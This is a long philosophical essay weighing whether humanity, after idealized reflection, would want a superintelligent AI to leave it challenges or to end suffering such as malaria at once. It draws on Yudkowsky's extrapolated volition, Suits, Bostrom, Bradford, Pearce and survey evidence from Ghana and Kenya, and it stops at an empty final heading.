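# Would humanity, on reflection, choose challenge or immediate relief?

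## The question and the idea of extrapolated wishes

Extrapolated volition is what a person, or humanity as a whole, would want after learning more, thinking longer and becoming more like the people they want to be. The term comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what a machine far more intelligent than its builders should do if they could get it to do anything. He answered that it should act on what people would want on reflection, which often differs from what they ask for. Such a machine could presumably solve most of the problems that now fill human lives, and writers disagree about whether humanity, on reflection, would want it to solve all of them.

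Suppose a disease kills half a million people a year. The machine could end it tomorrow, or it could stand back while human researchers, who are making headway, find the cure themselves in ten years. Waiting would mean five million deaths. It would also give several thousand researchers the main work of their careers and let humanity beat the disease by its own efforts, which some people care about a good deal. Restraint means a powerful benefactor leaves a problem for people to solve though it could solve the problem itself. Presumably few people, and patients least of all, would choose to wait if asked today. It is a separate question what they would choose after idealized reflection, that is, with more knowledge, more time to think, and a character closer to the one they wish they had. The disease is an easier case. The answer is much less clear for an unsolved theorem or the work of bringing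 up a child.

### Fred and the boxes

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea of extrapolated wishes with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, and a friend who hands him A because he asked for it has not really helped him.

Fred's mistake can be described in several ways. He will be disappointed when he opens A, whereas B would have satisfied him. He will look back and wish he had picked B. He wanted the box with the diamond in it all along. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. These descriptions all agree about the diamond, which is why the example seems so clear, but they don't all agree in the disease case. People who got the cure tomorrow would probably look back gladly, and so would the researchers who found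 it after ten years. Hindsight therefore supports both choices, though it leaves out the five million people who died. Knowing the facts may not settle the question either, since two people could agree on every fact about the disease and still disagree about how much it is worth to find the cure oneself.

Yudkowsky also lists what a friend might do for Fred: advise him, open both boxes, hand over B, quietly move the diamond into A, destroy A with a flamethrower, or let him take the empty box so that he chooses more carefully next time. The last option is a small example of restraint. A benefactor who knows what Fred wants must still decide how much to do for him.

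Yudkowsky makes the example harder by turning Fred into a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asking what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and today's Fred might not recognize the man he became. Even so, some of his present wishes apply directly. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system is.

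### The four conditions

Yudkowsky's formula for humanity's extrapolated volition describes what we would wish under four idealizing conditions, and he gives each a homely example.

The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more", because correcting the false belief changes the wish. For the disease, the relevant knowledge would include what ten more years of it are like for the people who have it, and what life without the research would be like for the people who would have done it.

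As an example of "thought faster", suppose you plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, you would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and you would prefer that. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well as longer.

The condition "were more the people we wished we were" matters most. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred in him, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, although Fred has, in the ordinary sense, decided on it. This condition complicates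 the present question because people differ in who they wish to be. Someone who would like to be braver might ask for harder problems, someone who would like to be kinder might find it unbearable to leave a stranger ill for the sake of research, and others would mostly like to be less driven.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" rules out modelling the person you would become if you made all your decisions in isolation. People change through their dealings with each other, so the extrapolation has to try to model those dealings too, including the social forces that make people nicer. Researchers and patients who had spent years among each other might change their views of the ten-year wait, though it is harder to say whether they would end up agreeing. The rest of the formula concerns how to combine many people's wishes into something a machine could act on.

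When a reader asked how anyone would extrapolate a wish, Yudkowsky described a detailed model of each mind. The model should approximate what your opinion would be if someone gave you new knowledge, had you think for a year, and then let you grow up for fifty years. He wanted the answer to be a matter of fact that a good enough predictor could get right or wrong. On that view, any claim that humanity would choose challenge or relief on reflection is a forecast.

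Arbital's later reference page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, restates the scheme for a single person in terms of three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, with some added self-control. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because you can guess what they would say if they had seen inside. The 2004 formula refers to people who "knew more", but the Arbital page describes people who know everything the machine knows and think as fast as it does, which is much further from anyone now alive.

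### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they help keep the argument clear.

Spread is unpredictability in what someone would want. There is little spread if you will predictably want a banana tomorrow or predictably not want one, and more if you have a 30% chance of wanting one that depends on things nobody can compute. Someone has a large spread on the disease question if their view of hardship would depend on which books they happened to read during their year of thinking.

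Muddle is self-contradiction in a wish, as when you would not want the banana once you had it but would complain indignantly if you did not get it. A researcher could be muddled about the cure in the same way, resentful if the machine solved the problem for her and ashamed if it did not.

An extrapolated wish's distance from your actual decision, or "ground zero", depends on how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now and how firm the steps were that led to it. At short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, your present self would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

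In the case of the disease, predicting that you would want the cure tomorrow is about as short an extrapolation as there is. Predicting that you would eventually be glad nobody handed it to you is a medium-distance extrapolation at best, at least if you are the patient. Yudkowsky thought that people helping other people should stay at short distance, because humans extrapolate badly and have an evolved tendency to meddle in each other's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. Yudkowsky let a machine extrapolate further, under different precautions. Still, forecasting restraint in matters of life and death requires much more trust in the extrapolation than forecasting relief does.

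For an unsolved theorem the distances look different, since some people already say, without any idealizing, that they wanted to solve it themselves.

### The result and the doing

In his online post *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares grants the common objection that a life without problems would be terrible. He guesses that a good future keeps obstacles and real opportunities to fail, while ending much senseless death. One commenter on the post drew the most useful distinction for this question, between problems that people tackle for the sake of the solution and problems that they tackle for fun. Cancer is clearly the first kind. If a button would eliminate it forever, the commenter wrote, "no sane person would refuse" to press it. People do crosswords for fun, so nobody wants the solution at the back read out.

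The same commenter suspected that problems do not divide neatly into those a machine should solve, such as cancer, and those it should leave to people, such as crosswords, because a problem is more absorbing, and ultimately more rewarding, when much depends on the answer. If so, a machine that solved everything important would also make the remaining problems less worth doing. The commenter wondered about substitutes, such as immersive simulations of the search for a cancer cure, but these might not satisfy someone who knew that no patient was waiting.

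In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks what doing something is worth apart from its results. He no longer thinks that making a discovery is valuable in its own right. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life was worse for it, because what mattered was the suffering he ended. Discoveries matter for what they bring about, which for Lederman includes the discoverer's joy and the understanding itself. He does count work that meets other people's needs as good in itself, and accepts that its end would be a real loss, though other goods could outweigh it. People could still take up what the philosopher Bernard Suits called "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", such as training for a marathon. But a disease is a necessary obstacle, so a marathon cannot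 fully replace the work of curing it.

In October 2026 mathematicians faced a version of this question when OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) counted more than 372 proofs or partial proofs of open problems in them. Tasmin Chu, early in her career, said that she grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, not for the answer. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on one conjecture, compared the release to a company dynamiting an archaeological dig, handing over the dinosaur bones and driving off. Terence Tao said that one cannot unhear a spoiler. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of statements that mathematicians sent in, Nicholas Williams called the release the end of an era and sad "for those of us who like to solve problems".

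The wish to do the work oneself is real, and strong in some people. The collection does not show much more than that. Its hosts asked for gut feeling, which is nearly the opposite of idealized reflection, and every contributor had already chosen a life of solving problems. Some of the distress was about ordinary needs, such as careers and grant applications. Not everyone grieved. Roman Sauer was stunned, and concluded that mathematicians must radically widen their view of what a mathematician does.

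Many mathematicians also said that they wanted something besides the result and the work of reaching it. In an open letter reported in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, 25 of them called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A week before the release, a mathematicians' advisory group had asked AI labs, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. That comes close to an actual request for restraint, but the group's reasons were human understanding and other scientists' lack of access to the models. Neither reason carries over neatly to medicine. A cure still works if nobody understands it, while a proof that nobody understands has lost much of its point for a mathematician.

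Mathematics also has problems that are both kinds at once. Later the same month, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The conjecture is a deep puzzle to the people who work on it, but as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains, it also has implications for fields from computational biology to database management. A proof that it is false reopens the question of how quickly some tasks in those fields could run, so preserving the puzzle would also have withheld that result from biologists.

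Bringing up a child is a more familiar case. Lederman reports a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a robot might one day teach and care for a child better than its parents could, without ever losing patience, and that parents who loved the child would then step aside. Lederman is unsure. He says that much of the work of care is small in scale, and that the value people get from helping each other might outweigh doing it worse. The benefits of good care go mostly to the child, while the parent does most of the caring. The disease case is similar, since patients want a cure and researchers want, in part, to do the work of finding it. Much of the dispute over restraint is about problems like these.

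### Three forecasts

Forecasts of what people would want after idealized reflection fall into three broad kinds. The first is challenge, where people would want effortful activity with a real chance of failure, partly for its own sake, and would want a powerful machine to leave them some. The second is relief, where they would want suffering and need to end as fast as possible, no matter who ends them. The third is rest, where they would want calm, leisure or contentment for its own sake, not as recovery for more work.

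Challenge and relief are largely compatible. People can still play chess after a disease is cured, and leaving a crossword unsolved hurts nobody. The two conflict only where relief removes a challenge that people wanted, or where keeping a challenge means leaving someone in need. Leaving people in need also conflicts with rest, because they have to work to meet their needs even if they would rather rest.

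The disease that opened this section has both features, since a cure tomorrow would take away the researchers' problem and delaying it would leave patients ill. But the writers may disagree about this case less than it seems. Soares wants senseless death to end. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's extrapolated wish would be for "emergency first aid", without a machine doing humanity's work or deciding its future. Neither seems likely to favor ten more years of a deadly disease. They start to disagree over needs that seldom kill anyone and that people build their lives around meeting, such as teaching the young or looking after an ageing parent.

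## The case that reflection would favor challenge

Those who expect humanity to want challenge also expect a powerful machine to do a great deal for it first. Yudkowsky didn't list what his "emergency first aid" would include, but he clearly meant something large. He described ageing and dying as a background rule of the present world, and called it the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. A machine that ended ageing would change human life more than any invention so far. He guessed that the machine would then leave most other things to people.

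The guess depends on what a machine could know as well as on what people want. Yudkowsky expected extrapolated wishes to agree most where the need was most obvious, so a machine could be confident, without modelling anyone closely, that people want to survive. It would be much less sure how they want to spend their lives, and he wanted it to leave options open where it could not tell. If it cannot predict whether a farmer would, on reflection, go on farming or retire, it should leave the farm alone. That restraint is not evidence that she loves farming, and it would make sense even if nobody cared for challenge.

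In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 list of his positions, Yudkowsky imagined that a beneficial superintelligence might set up a world that works by better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and vanish when nobody needed it any more. In the 2004 essay he had wanted such rules to be few enough for people to learn them all and regular enough to predict and use. If every wound healed in an hour, for example, people could plan around that as they plan around gravity, and nobody would have to ask the machine for treatment. A machine that treated patients one by one, and decided who came first, would have much more say in their lives.

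Under better rules, a deadly disease might stop existing, so even this restrained machine would take away the problem the disease's researchers were working on. It would not tell them what to do next. Yudkowsky feared a machine that would, and cited *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people alive and free of pain at the cost of liberty and most other things people love. Still, he called his own picture the thought of a merely human mind and said he had no right to program it into an AI.

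In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Soares argues partly that consequences should be in proportion to mistakes. He would keep real decisions with real consequences, but stop a brief lapse of judgment from leading to something horrific and irreversible. On that view, someone who neglects a business for years could still lose it, but someone who glances at a phone while driving could no longer kill a child. He would also end bad things that happen to good people for no reason. That would presumably include an ageing parent's dementia, and with it the years of care. A small child's need for teaching would presumably stay, because it is not a misfortune.

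None of these writers defends leaving grave suffering in place so that people have something to do. In "High Challenge", a 2008 essay listed among the readings in *Fun Theory*, an online guide to thinking about what would make a future enjoyable, Yudkowsky imagines someone who has worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years, learning new skills and making friends along the way. An alien superintelligence then offers them a cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky says they should take it, because one patient's suffering outweighs any fun they had with the problem.

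Bostrom is just as unwilling to defend natural harms. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes a footnote from Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* that imagines an advanced civilization arriving on Earth and insisting on preserving the ecosystem in its natural splendor, including predators such as psychopaths.

### The argument in four steps

The argument for restraint, put together from these writings, has four steps:

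1. People are happier when they steer their own lives.
2. A game that plays itself stops being worth playing.
3. People want to have done things, and not only to have the results.
4. People who chose a life of ease would come to regret it.

If all of this is right, people who knew more and thought longer would presumably ask a powerful benefactor to leave them some real problems. The claims about happiness and regret are factual, so someone could in principle check them. Whether a game is worth playing is a value judgment. Many people now want to have done things, but that bears on the forecast only if they would still want it after reflection.

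Judgments of value can also support a forecast if reflection would lead people to share them. In 2004, Yudkowsky made this point about morality in general, writing that if some chain of moral reasoning would persuade every open-minded listener, extrapolating people's wishes would produce it anyway. He did not expect to find such a chain.

### Steering one's own life

Yudkowsky, who describes himself as strongly individualistic, called it a known principle of psychology that people are happier when they steer their own lives and do their own interesting work. The most relevant evidence is in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of empirical studies of people who do not work, written with advanced AI in mind. It reports that involuntary job loss harms people, and that the severity depends heavily on safety nets and cultural norms about work. It also takes the evidence on sudden wealth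 as a sign that work has value beyond the money. For people who live without jobs long-term, however, wellbeing depends more on whether they chose that life and whether it suits them than on the lack of work itself.

These findings support the part about steering much better than the part about work. A woman who retires early to read and garden is steering her life as much as the colleague who stays on. So Yudkowsky's factual claim looks roughly right, but it is a reason to give people a choice, and some will choose rest. It can also be a reason for relief, since someone who spends three days a week on dialysis would have far more control over their life after a cure.

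An important limit of this evidence is that everyone in such studies lives in a world that still depends on human effort. Even retired people usually have grandchildren to mind or friends who rely on them. Nobody has yet studied people whose help is of no use to anyone.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes keeping some useful work for people. AI would take over tasks people dislike, such as repetitive, dangerous and monotonous work, and leave the ones that bring joy and meaning. The paper warns that a universal basic income could create a "meaning vacuum", and recommends using the gains from AI to fund socially valuable jobs instead. Those jobs would help people who want to work but, if the findings on voluntariness hold, would do much less for people who would rather have the money and the time.

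### The game that plays itself

"High Challenge" starts from a computer game whose tasks take effort. Someone could write a program that plays the game whenever the player is stuck or bored. But then one programmer would be making the game harder while another made it easier, so why not make it easy from the start? Yudkowsky follows this reasoning until the player is staring forever at a screen that displays "YOU WIN", or has built a robot to do the staring.

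He concluded that a long-run purpose in life has to be good to pursue, not only good to achieve. Ending cancer is a goal about the state of the world, so nothing is left to do once nobody has cancer, whereas a friendship or a craft is a process that people can want to continue.

Hardly anyone would defend the screen, so this value judgment is probably safe. It shows that some difficulty is worth having, but not that the difficulty has to come from problems that hurt somebody, since a game designer made up the difficulty in the example. No one in this group treats challenge as the only good. *Fun Theory* lists it beside pleasure, love, learning and company, and warns against picking one value and maximizing it.

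One commenter on Soares's post suggested that a superintelligence should act like a game developer, predicting how much difficulty each person wants and arranging things so that anyone can reach any goal with a satisfying amount of effort. The proposal accommodates people who want no difficulty, but it fails a test in "High Challenge". Yudkowsky wrote there that in a race, it matters that the other runners are real, that you might lose, and that no outside power has chosen you as the winner. If the superintelligence has arranged for your effort to succeed, making the effort differs from pressing a "Win" button only in taking longer.

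By this test, people must sometimes fail at things they care about, and the machine must let them. A limit on the damage, like the one Soares wants, would help, but losing a business or a long-held hope can still hurt for years. Anyone who predicts that people would choose challenge on reflection must also predict that they would accept such losses.

### With nothing left to do but play

Bernard Suits took a similar thought further in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue that The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes at length. In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper plays all summer while the ants store food, and he dies in winter. Suits makes him a philosopher who defends play. Suits argued that every game has a goal that you can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the most efficient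 means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. Players accept those rules just because they make the game possible, and Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude.

Work is different because people do it for the sake of something else. They give up leisure, for example, to survive, and ideally they would eliminate the need for such sacrifices. Suits compared this to preventive medicine, which would also become unnecessary if it succeeded completely.

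He then imagined that it had succeeded. In the Utopia that New Statesman (2019) describes, people get whatever they want by snapping their fingers, including a beautiful house or a complete scientific understanding of the universe. After a while they go back to building houses with carpentry and bricklaying, because it takes skill. They spend their lives mainly playing games, that is, reaching their ends by needlessly difficult means.

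This is a prediction that people would seek challenge, but it gives a benefactor no reason to hold back help. The Utopians already have everything and make their own difficulties, so a machine could give people such a world without withholding anything.

Suits also saw that people might be unable to bear a life of nothing but play. One of his Utopians, John Striver, wants to work, and his boredom brings the Utopia down. In the Grasshopper's recurring dream, he persuades people one by one that what they took for work is really a game, and each vanishes. Research Outreach (2020), presenting Deborah Vossen's work on Suits, explains that people who did nothing but play would eventually realize that none of their striving served a valuable end. They would then face "oblivion or delusion", because they would not want to live without believing they were doing something useful.

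The philosopher Christopher Yorke argues that better games would not solve the problem. If Utopian games resemble ours, they cannot make an endless life tolerable. If they are very different, people today cannot know what they would be like, and so have no good reason to aim for that life. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) discusses this criticism and adds that nothing of value in such a world depends on whether anyone wins.

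If Vossen is right, a benefactor would have to leave people something useful to do. But work is useful only if somebody needs the result, so somebody would have to stay in need. The claim that people would despair without useful work is also empirical, and so far only imagined cases support it.

Skepticus, the Grasshopper's disciple, takes the more moderate view that people "are not, and do not want to be, wholly grasshoppers or wholly ants". The Grasshopper replies that everyone is really a grasshopper, and that even carpenters and politicians are unknowingly playing games. Skepticus's view fits better with the evidence on people without jobs, where much depends on whether they chose to stop working.

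In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) takes up the same question for a world with superintelligence. He uses "post-instrumentality" for a condition in which no practical purpose needs human effort. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as a fairly superficial problem, which a richer culture of leisure could solve. The deeper problem, in his view, is that many leisure activities would lose their point too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny machines could condition the body during sleep, or to study if an AI could write new skills straight into the brain.

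Bostrom is still optimistic. He expects great pleasure and beauty, and he thinks AI could design absorbing tasks for people, which he calls artificial purpose. He also suggests that people might find enough meaning in loving and appreciating what is good, even if they no longer produced any of it. Such a future would offer contentment as much as challenge, and nobody would have to withhold anything to bring it about.

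Hammerton complains that Bostrom never weighs these pleasures against the lost purpose, so readers cannot tell whether the pleasures make up for the loss. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* similarly objected that the book surveys possible answers when it should make predictions. Agatonović (2025), in a journal article on the book, notes that people have traditionally realized themselves through work and worries about a world in which machines dominate work. Lives spent in appreciation would suit some people better than others, and *Deep Utopia* does not predict how many would choose them.

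### Doing it oneself

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, discussing Bostrom, points out that people could already hire a helicopter to take them to the top of Everest, but everyone would call that cheating. Climbers want to have climbed the mountain, not just to be at the top. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein 2016) notes that many people greatly value achievement and make significant sacrifices for it, although the philosopher Roderick Chisholm left it out of his 1968 list of things that Western philosophers had thought good in themselves.

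The most developed account of why achievement matters comes from Gwen Bradford. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that an achievement's product, such as a work of art or a cure for cancer, cannot account for all of its value. She defends a form of perfectionism, the view that exercising characteristically human capacities is good in itself. The will is one of these capacities, and difficult activities exercise it, so on her view difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, introduces her book *Achievement* (2015) with the examples of running a marathon and writing a novel.

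If Bradford is right, ten years of research on a disease would have a value that a cure from a machine lacks. That would not show that the research is worth the lives lost in the meantime, because her theory doesn't make those deaths matter any less. Her view also conflicts with Lederman's, since on her account some of the value of Fleming's discovery would lie in how hard it was.

*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects to the difficulty view from within perfectionism. It accepts much of the view but argues that considering only the will gives the wrong results in some central cases. It instead defines an achievement as an activity that fully exercises any of a range of human capacities. If this is right, a pianist who plays beautifully without much struggle may achieve as much as one who struggles with every bar, and a world with less hardship need not contain less achievement.

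Even on Bradford's account, a benefactor would seldom have to withhold help. Climbing Everest is still worthwhile though a helicopter could make the trip and thousands of people have already climbed it. Discoveries are an exception, because once a machine has published a proof, no person can be the first to find it. The machine could withhold the answer until someone asked, but a single person who asked and shared it would spoil the problem for everyone else. If the answer had a medical use, patients would have strong reason to ask. Care is another exception, because a patient who gets the best available help from a machine no longer needs it from a daughter who wanted to give it.

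### Regret

Yudkowsky gave predictable regret a good deal of weight. He wrote that if people would scream later, the rules should change now. He also thought that people's wiser future selves should find it much easier to stop a machine from acting than to make it act, because people can trust a warning from distant future selves more readily than an instruction. So if people would regret a life of ease, that would be a strong reason not to build one for them.

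It is less clear that people would regret choosing a life of ease. Yudkowsky remarks in "High Challenge" that endless laziness sounds like good news to someone who still has to work, which suggests that the appeal wears off. It probably does for many people, much as a long holiday can. But the findings in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* don't suggest that people who freely choose a life without a job generally suffer for it. Someone can be content and still wish they had done more, but regret seems more likely among people forced into idleness by circumstances than among people who choose it.

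The prediction is weakest in the extreme case. Yudkowsky writes that, being human, he does not wish to become a happy blob. His objection is based on what he wants now, since the blob itself would regret nothing.

A commenter on Soares's post made the same argument about people kept happy by a machine that stimulates their brains directly. The commenter wrote that these people would still have a problem according to the values they held before, and that those values ought to count for something. Perhaps they ought to, but that is a value judgment, and it applies to whatever a person valued before. Someone who had always longed for stillness could use it to defend a much quieter life.

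Regret also depends on what people can undo. A machine that withholds a proof for ten years can still publish it, but it cannot take back a published proof. People who die waiting for a cure cannot be brought back. Fear of regret is therefore a fair reason to hold back on puzzles that have no other use and to provide relief when lives are at stake, much as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. It is less useful for deciding who should provide care. A woman who lets a machine look after her dying father may later wish she had done it herself, though he may have been more comfortable in the machine's care.

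## The case that reflection would favor ending suffering first

The relief forecast starts from the first of Yudkowsky's four conditions, that people "knew more". Someone who knew everything relevant about a disease would know what it is like to lie awake with it, or to sit beside a child who is dying of it. On this forecast, nobody who fully understood that would ask the patient to keep suffering so that someone else could enjoy finding the cure.

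Writers who expect people to want challenge concede most of this for grave illness. But much suffering isn't fatal, and the two forecasts differ on how people would treat it. Soares writes in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* that the goal "is not to alleviate every ounce of discomfort", and he would keep obstacles in the world. Someone with long-term depression, or back pain that surgery can't fix, may wonder whether he would call her condition a senseless misfortune or an obstacle worth keeping. If the relief forecast is right, the answer wouldn't matter, because people would put ending her suffering ahead of anyone's wish for obstacles.

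### Understanding agony

David Pearce, a British transhumanist philosopher, wants to phase out the biology of involuntary suffering. HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects his side of many arguments on LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky published much of his work. Readers there often took seriously the idea of living for centuries or becoming far more intelligent, and Pearce asked why ending involuntary suffering should seem more extreme. He also told them that "time hangs heavy" for hundreds of millions of people, and that the promise of greater intelligence without greater well-being does not appeal to them.

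Ending only involuntary suffering would still let people choose painful challenges such as marathons. Pearce tentatively predicts gradients of bliss rather than one unchanging state for everyone. He hoped that utilitarians of different schools could agree on a future in which the range of feeling moves upward and no new experience falls below "hedonic zero", the point where experience turns bad. A chess player could presumably still be happier winning than losing, without ever being miserable. That would keep much of what lovers of challenge want, unless a loss has to hurt for the game to matter.

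Pearce's argument that understanding leads to relief grew out of his objection to an example in a guide to decision theory on the site. The guide's model of a rational agent was a woman named Jane choosing a hamburger, and Pearce objected that she was ignoring a much stronger preference, the cow's. Replying to a reader called Khafra, he compared Jane with Jill, another woman in a slaveholding society. Both want a comfortable life, and both know that their slaves want freedom more than they want comfort. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because she can feel her own wish and can only infer theirs. Pearce thought Jane was wrong to conclude that her wish matters more because it is the one she can feel.

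In a reply to another reader, he doubted that anyone could understand extreme distress and stay indifferent to it, because "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience itself". If so, a researcher who still wanted the ten-year wait would not yet understand what it is like for the patients, and understanding it would change her mind even if she became no kinder.

Pearce's argument applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. A parent who holds a crying child still for an injection minds the crying but goes ahead anyway. Minding someone's pain doesn't settle what to do about it, so Pearce also needs his other premise, that a rational person weighs every preference by its strength. By that premise, someone who knew more would have to consider the researcher's joy as fully as the patient's pain. This doesn't change the conclusion when the disease is deadly, but it might if the choice were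 between one person's life work and another's occasional headaches.

Pearce may also have made his claim true by definition. He argues that someone who enjoys watching a creature squirm misrepresents what it feels, because the enjoyment distorts their idea of it. If remaining unmoved counts as failing to understand, no observation could count against his claim. Yudkowsky wanted a claim about extrapolated wishes that could turn out wrong. Pearce's argument supports such a claim only if it includes the prediction that people who learn more about others' pain will care more about ending it.

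Pearce gave such a prediction some support when he replied to a reader who had stressed how much human experience varies. He agreed that it does, but said that no group of people, however unusual, enjoys being waterboarded, and that masochists would stop enjoying pain if a drug blocked their natural opioids. If he is right, people's extrapolated wishes should agree much more about ending agony than about what to do afterward. Pearce was less sure what would happen then. He wrote that nobody could rule out a superintelligence that turned people into "utilitronium", roughly matter arranged to hold as much pleasure as possible, and that this looked like the inescapable result of applying classical utilitarianism on a cosmic scale.

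### Ten more years of malaria

The invented disease in the opening section killed half a million people a year, which is close to the toll of malaria. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. If a machine could end malaria now but we left the work to human researchers for ten years, and if deaths stayed level, 6.1 million people would die in the meantime. Most would be children under five, and about 5.8 million of the deaths would be in WHO's African Region.

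The other side of the comparison is the people who would have the satisfaction of finding the cure. Ten thousand is probably a generous estimate of how many could feel that the discovery was partly theirs, and it would mean 610 deaths for each of them. With a hundred thousand researchers, it would be 61. To get down to one death each, 6.1 million people would have to share the discovery, roughly the population of Denmark.

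Counting years gives a similar result. If each person who dies loses fifty years of life, the delay takes away 305 million years of life and gives ten thousand researchers a hundred thousand years of absorbing work. That is about three thousand years of life lost for every year of work. A commenter on Soares's post wrote, about the prospect of a cancer cure depriving a handful of researchers of their satisfaction and a Nobel Prize, "I'm sure we can manage".

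Someone who favored waiting could count more people who would benefit, since all of humanity might be proud to have beaten malaria by its own efforts. With about 8.2 billion people alive, there would be one death for every 1,300 or so who felt proud. Philosophers disagree about whether many small benefits can ever add up to outweigh a death, so this argument is harder to dismiss by arithmetic. But under idealized reflection, people would know that a machine had held the cure all along, and how many children had died while it waited. They would probably feel little pride, least of all the researchers, many of whom presumably chose to work on malaria because of the children.

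The sum is crude, partly because deaths may not stay level. They could fall, since new tools prevented an estimated million deaths in 2024, and WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) counts 25 countries that are rolling out vaccines. They could also rise, since cases went up by nine million in 2024 and health workers have confirmed or suspect drug resistance in at least eight African countries. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) also lists shrinking donor funding as a threat. The sum leaves out people who fall ill and recover, and 282 million cases a year would come to about 2.8 billion in ten years. It also assumes that the researchers succeed on schedule. The toll would be higher if they failed, and lower if what they learned helped against other diseases, though presumably the machine could supply that knowledge too.

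The largest simplification is the assumption that a cure would be enough. Doctors can already treat malaria, but many people die because nets, tests and drugs don't reach them. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, while the target for 2025 was $9.3 billion. So a better drug alone would not save 610,000 people a year. The machine would also have to get it to them.

The funding gap is a problem for the relief forecast, because it comes to about 66 cents for each person alive and people have not closed it. If humanity deep down wants suffering to end first, its failure to do more now needs an explanation. A reasonable one is that most people seldom think about malaria and have never seen a child die of it, and idealized reflection should remove that kind of ignorance. But the forecast then depends heavily on how much knowledge changes what people want.

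### What people in poverty choose

Many of the people who would wait for that cure are poor, and they have had little part in this debate. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked 1,820 people in four regions of Ghana and Kenya about a related choice. Their consumption averaged $329 per person. The team picked areas with high poverty and many deaths among young children, then identified poor households using a poverty index and help from community leaders. 94% of the people they approached took part.

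The interviewers asked what people would pay, in installments over ten years, to slightly lower their own or their child's risk of dying. Economists use such answers to work out the value people place on preventing one death. If a thousand people would each pay $40 to cut their risk by one in a thousand, together they would pay $40,000 to prevent, on average, one death among them. Many respondents had little schooling, so the interviewers first used pictures to teach them about probability and tested their understanding. In a second exercise, respondents imagined making decisions for their community. They chose between programs that would save people of different ages, and between saving lives and giving cash to poor families.

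Survey respondents favored saving lives, especially young children's. *Measuring people's preferences*, a summary by IDinsight, the research group that ran the survey, gives a central value for preventing a death of $40,721 for people aged five and over and $65,906 for younger children. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that funded the survey, had been using its own staff's judgments to compare charities. The respondents' value for preventing a young child's death was 4.9 times the staff's median.

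IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* found that about a quarter of respondents would never choose a cash program over one that saved one more child, however many families received cash. The pattern had been similar in 2019. IDinsight could not tell whether these people held a deep moral conviction or were refusing to engage with the question.

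This is indirect evidence for relief, because both options in the survey were forms of relief, and respondents weren't asked whether a disease should continue so that scientists could work on ending it. Still, they often ranked a child's life above money that their communities badly needed, and they would probably not rank it below a stranger's career. Many said that no sum of money can match the value of a person's life. Many others said that everyone has the potential to achieve something of economic and social value over a lifetime. This second reason gives challenge some weight because it values what a child might go on to do, but the child must survive to do it.

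The survey has limits. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) says that the charity still bases its values partly on the survey, yet in a working document GiveWell doubts that the results represent a "true, credible set of preferences". People may not actually pay what they say they would. Redfern and colleagues note that the second exercise may have tilted people toward saving lives because it offered the certainty of saving them. And an answer in one interview isn't the result of long reflection, particularly if hardship has limited what people think to hope for.

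### Who can afford to wait

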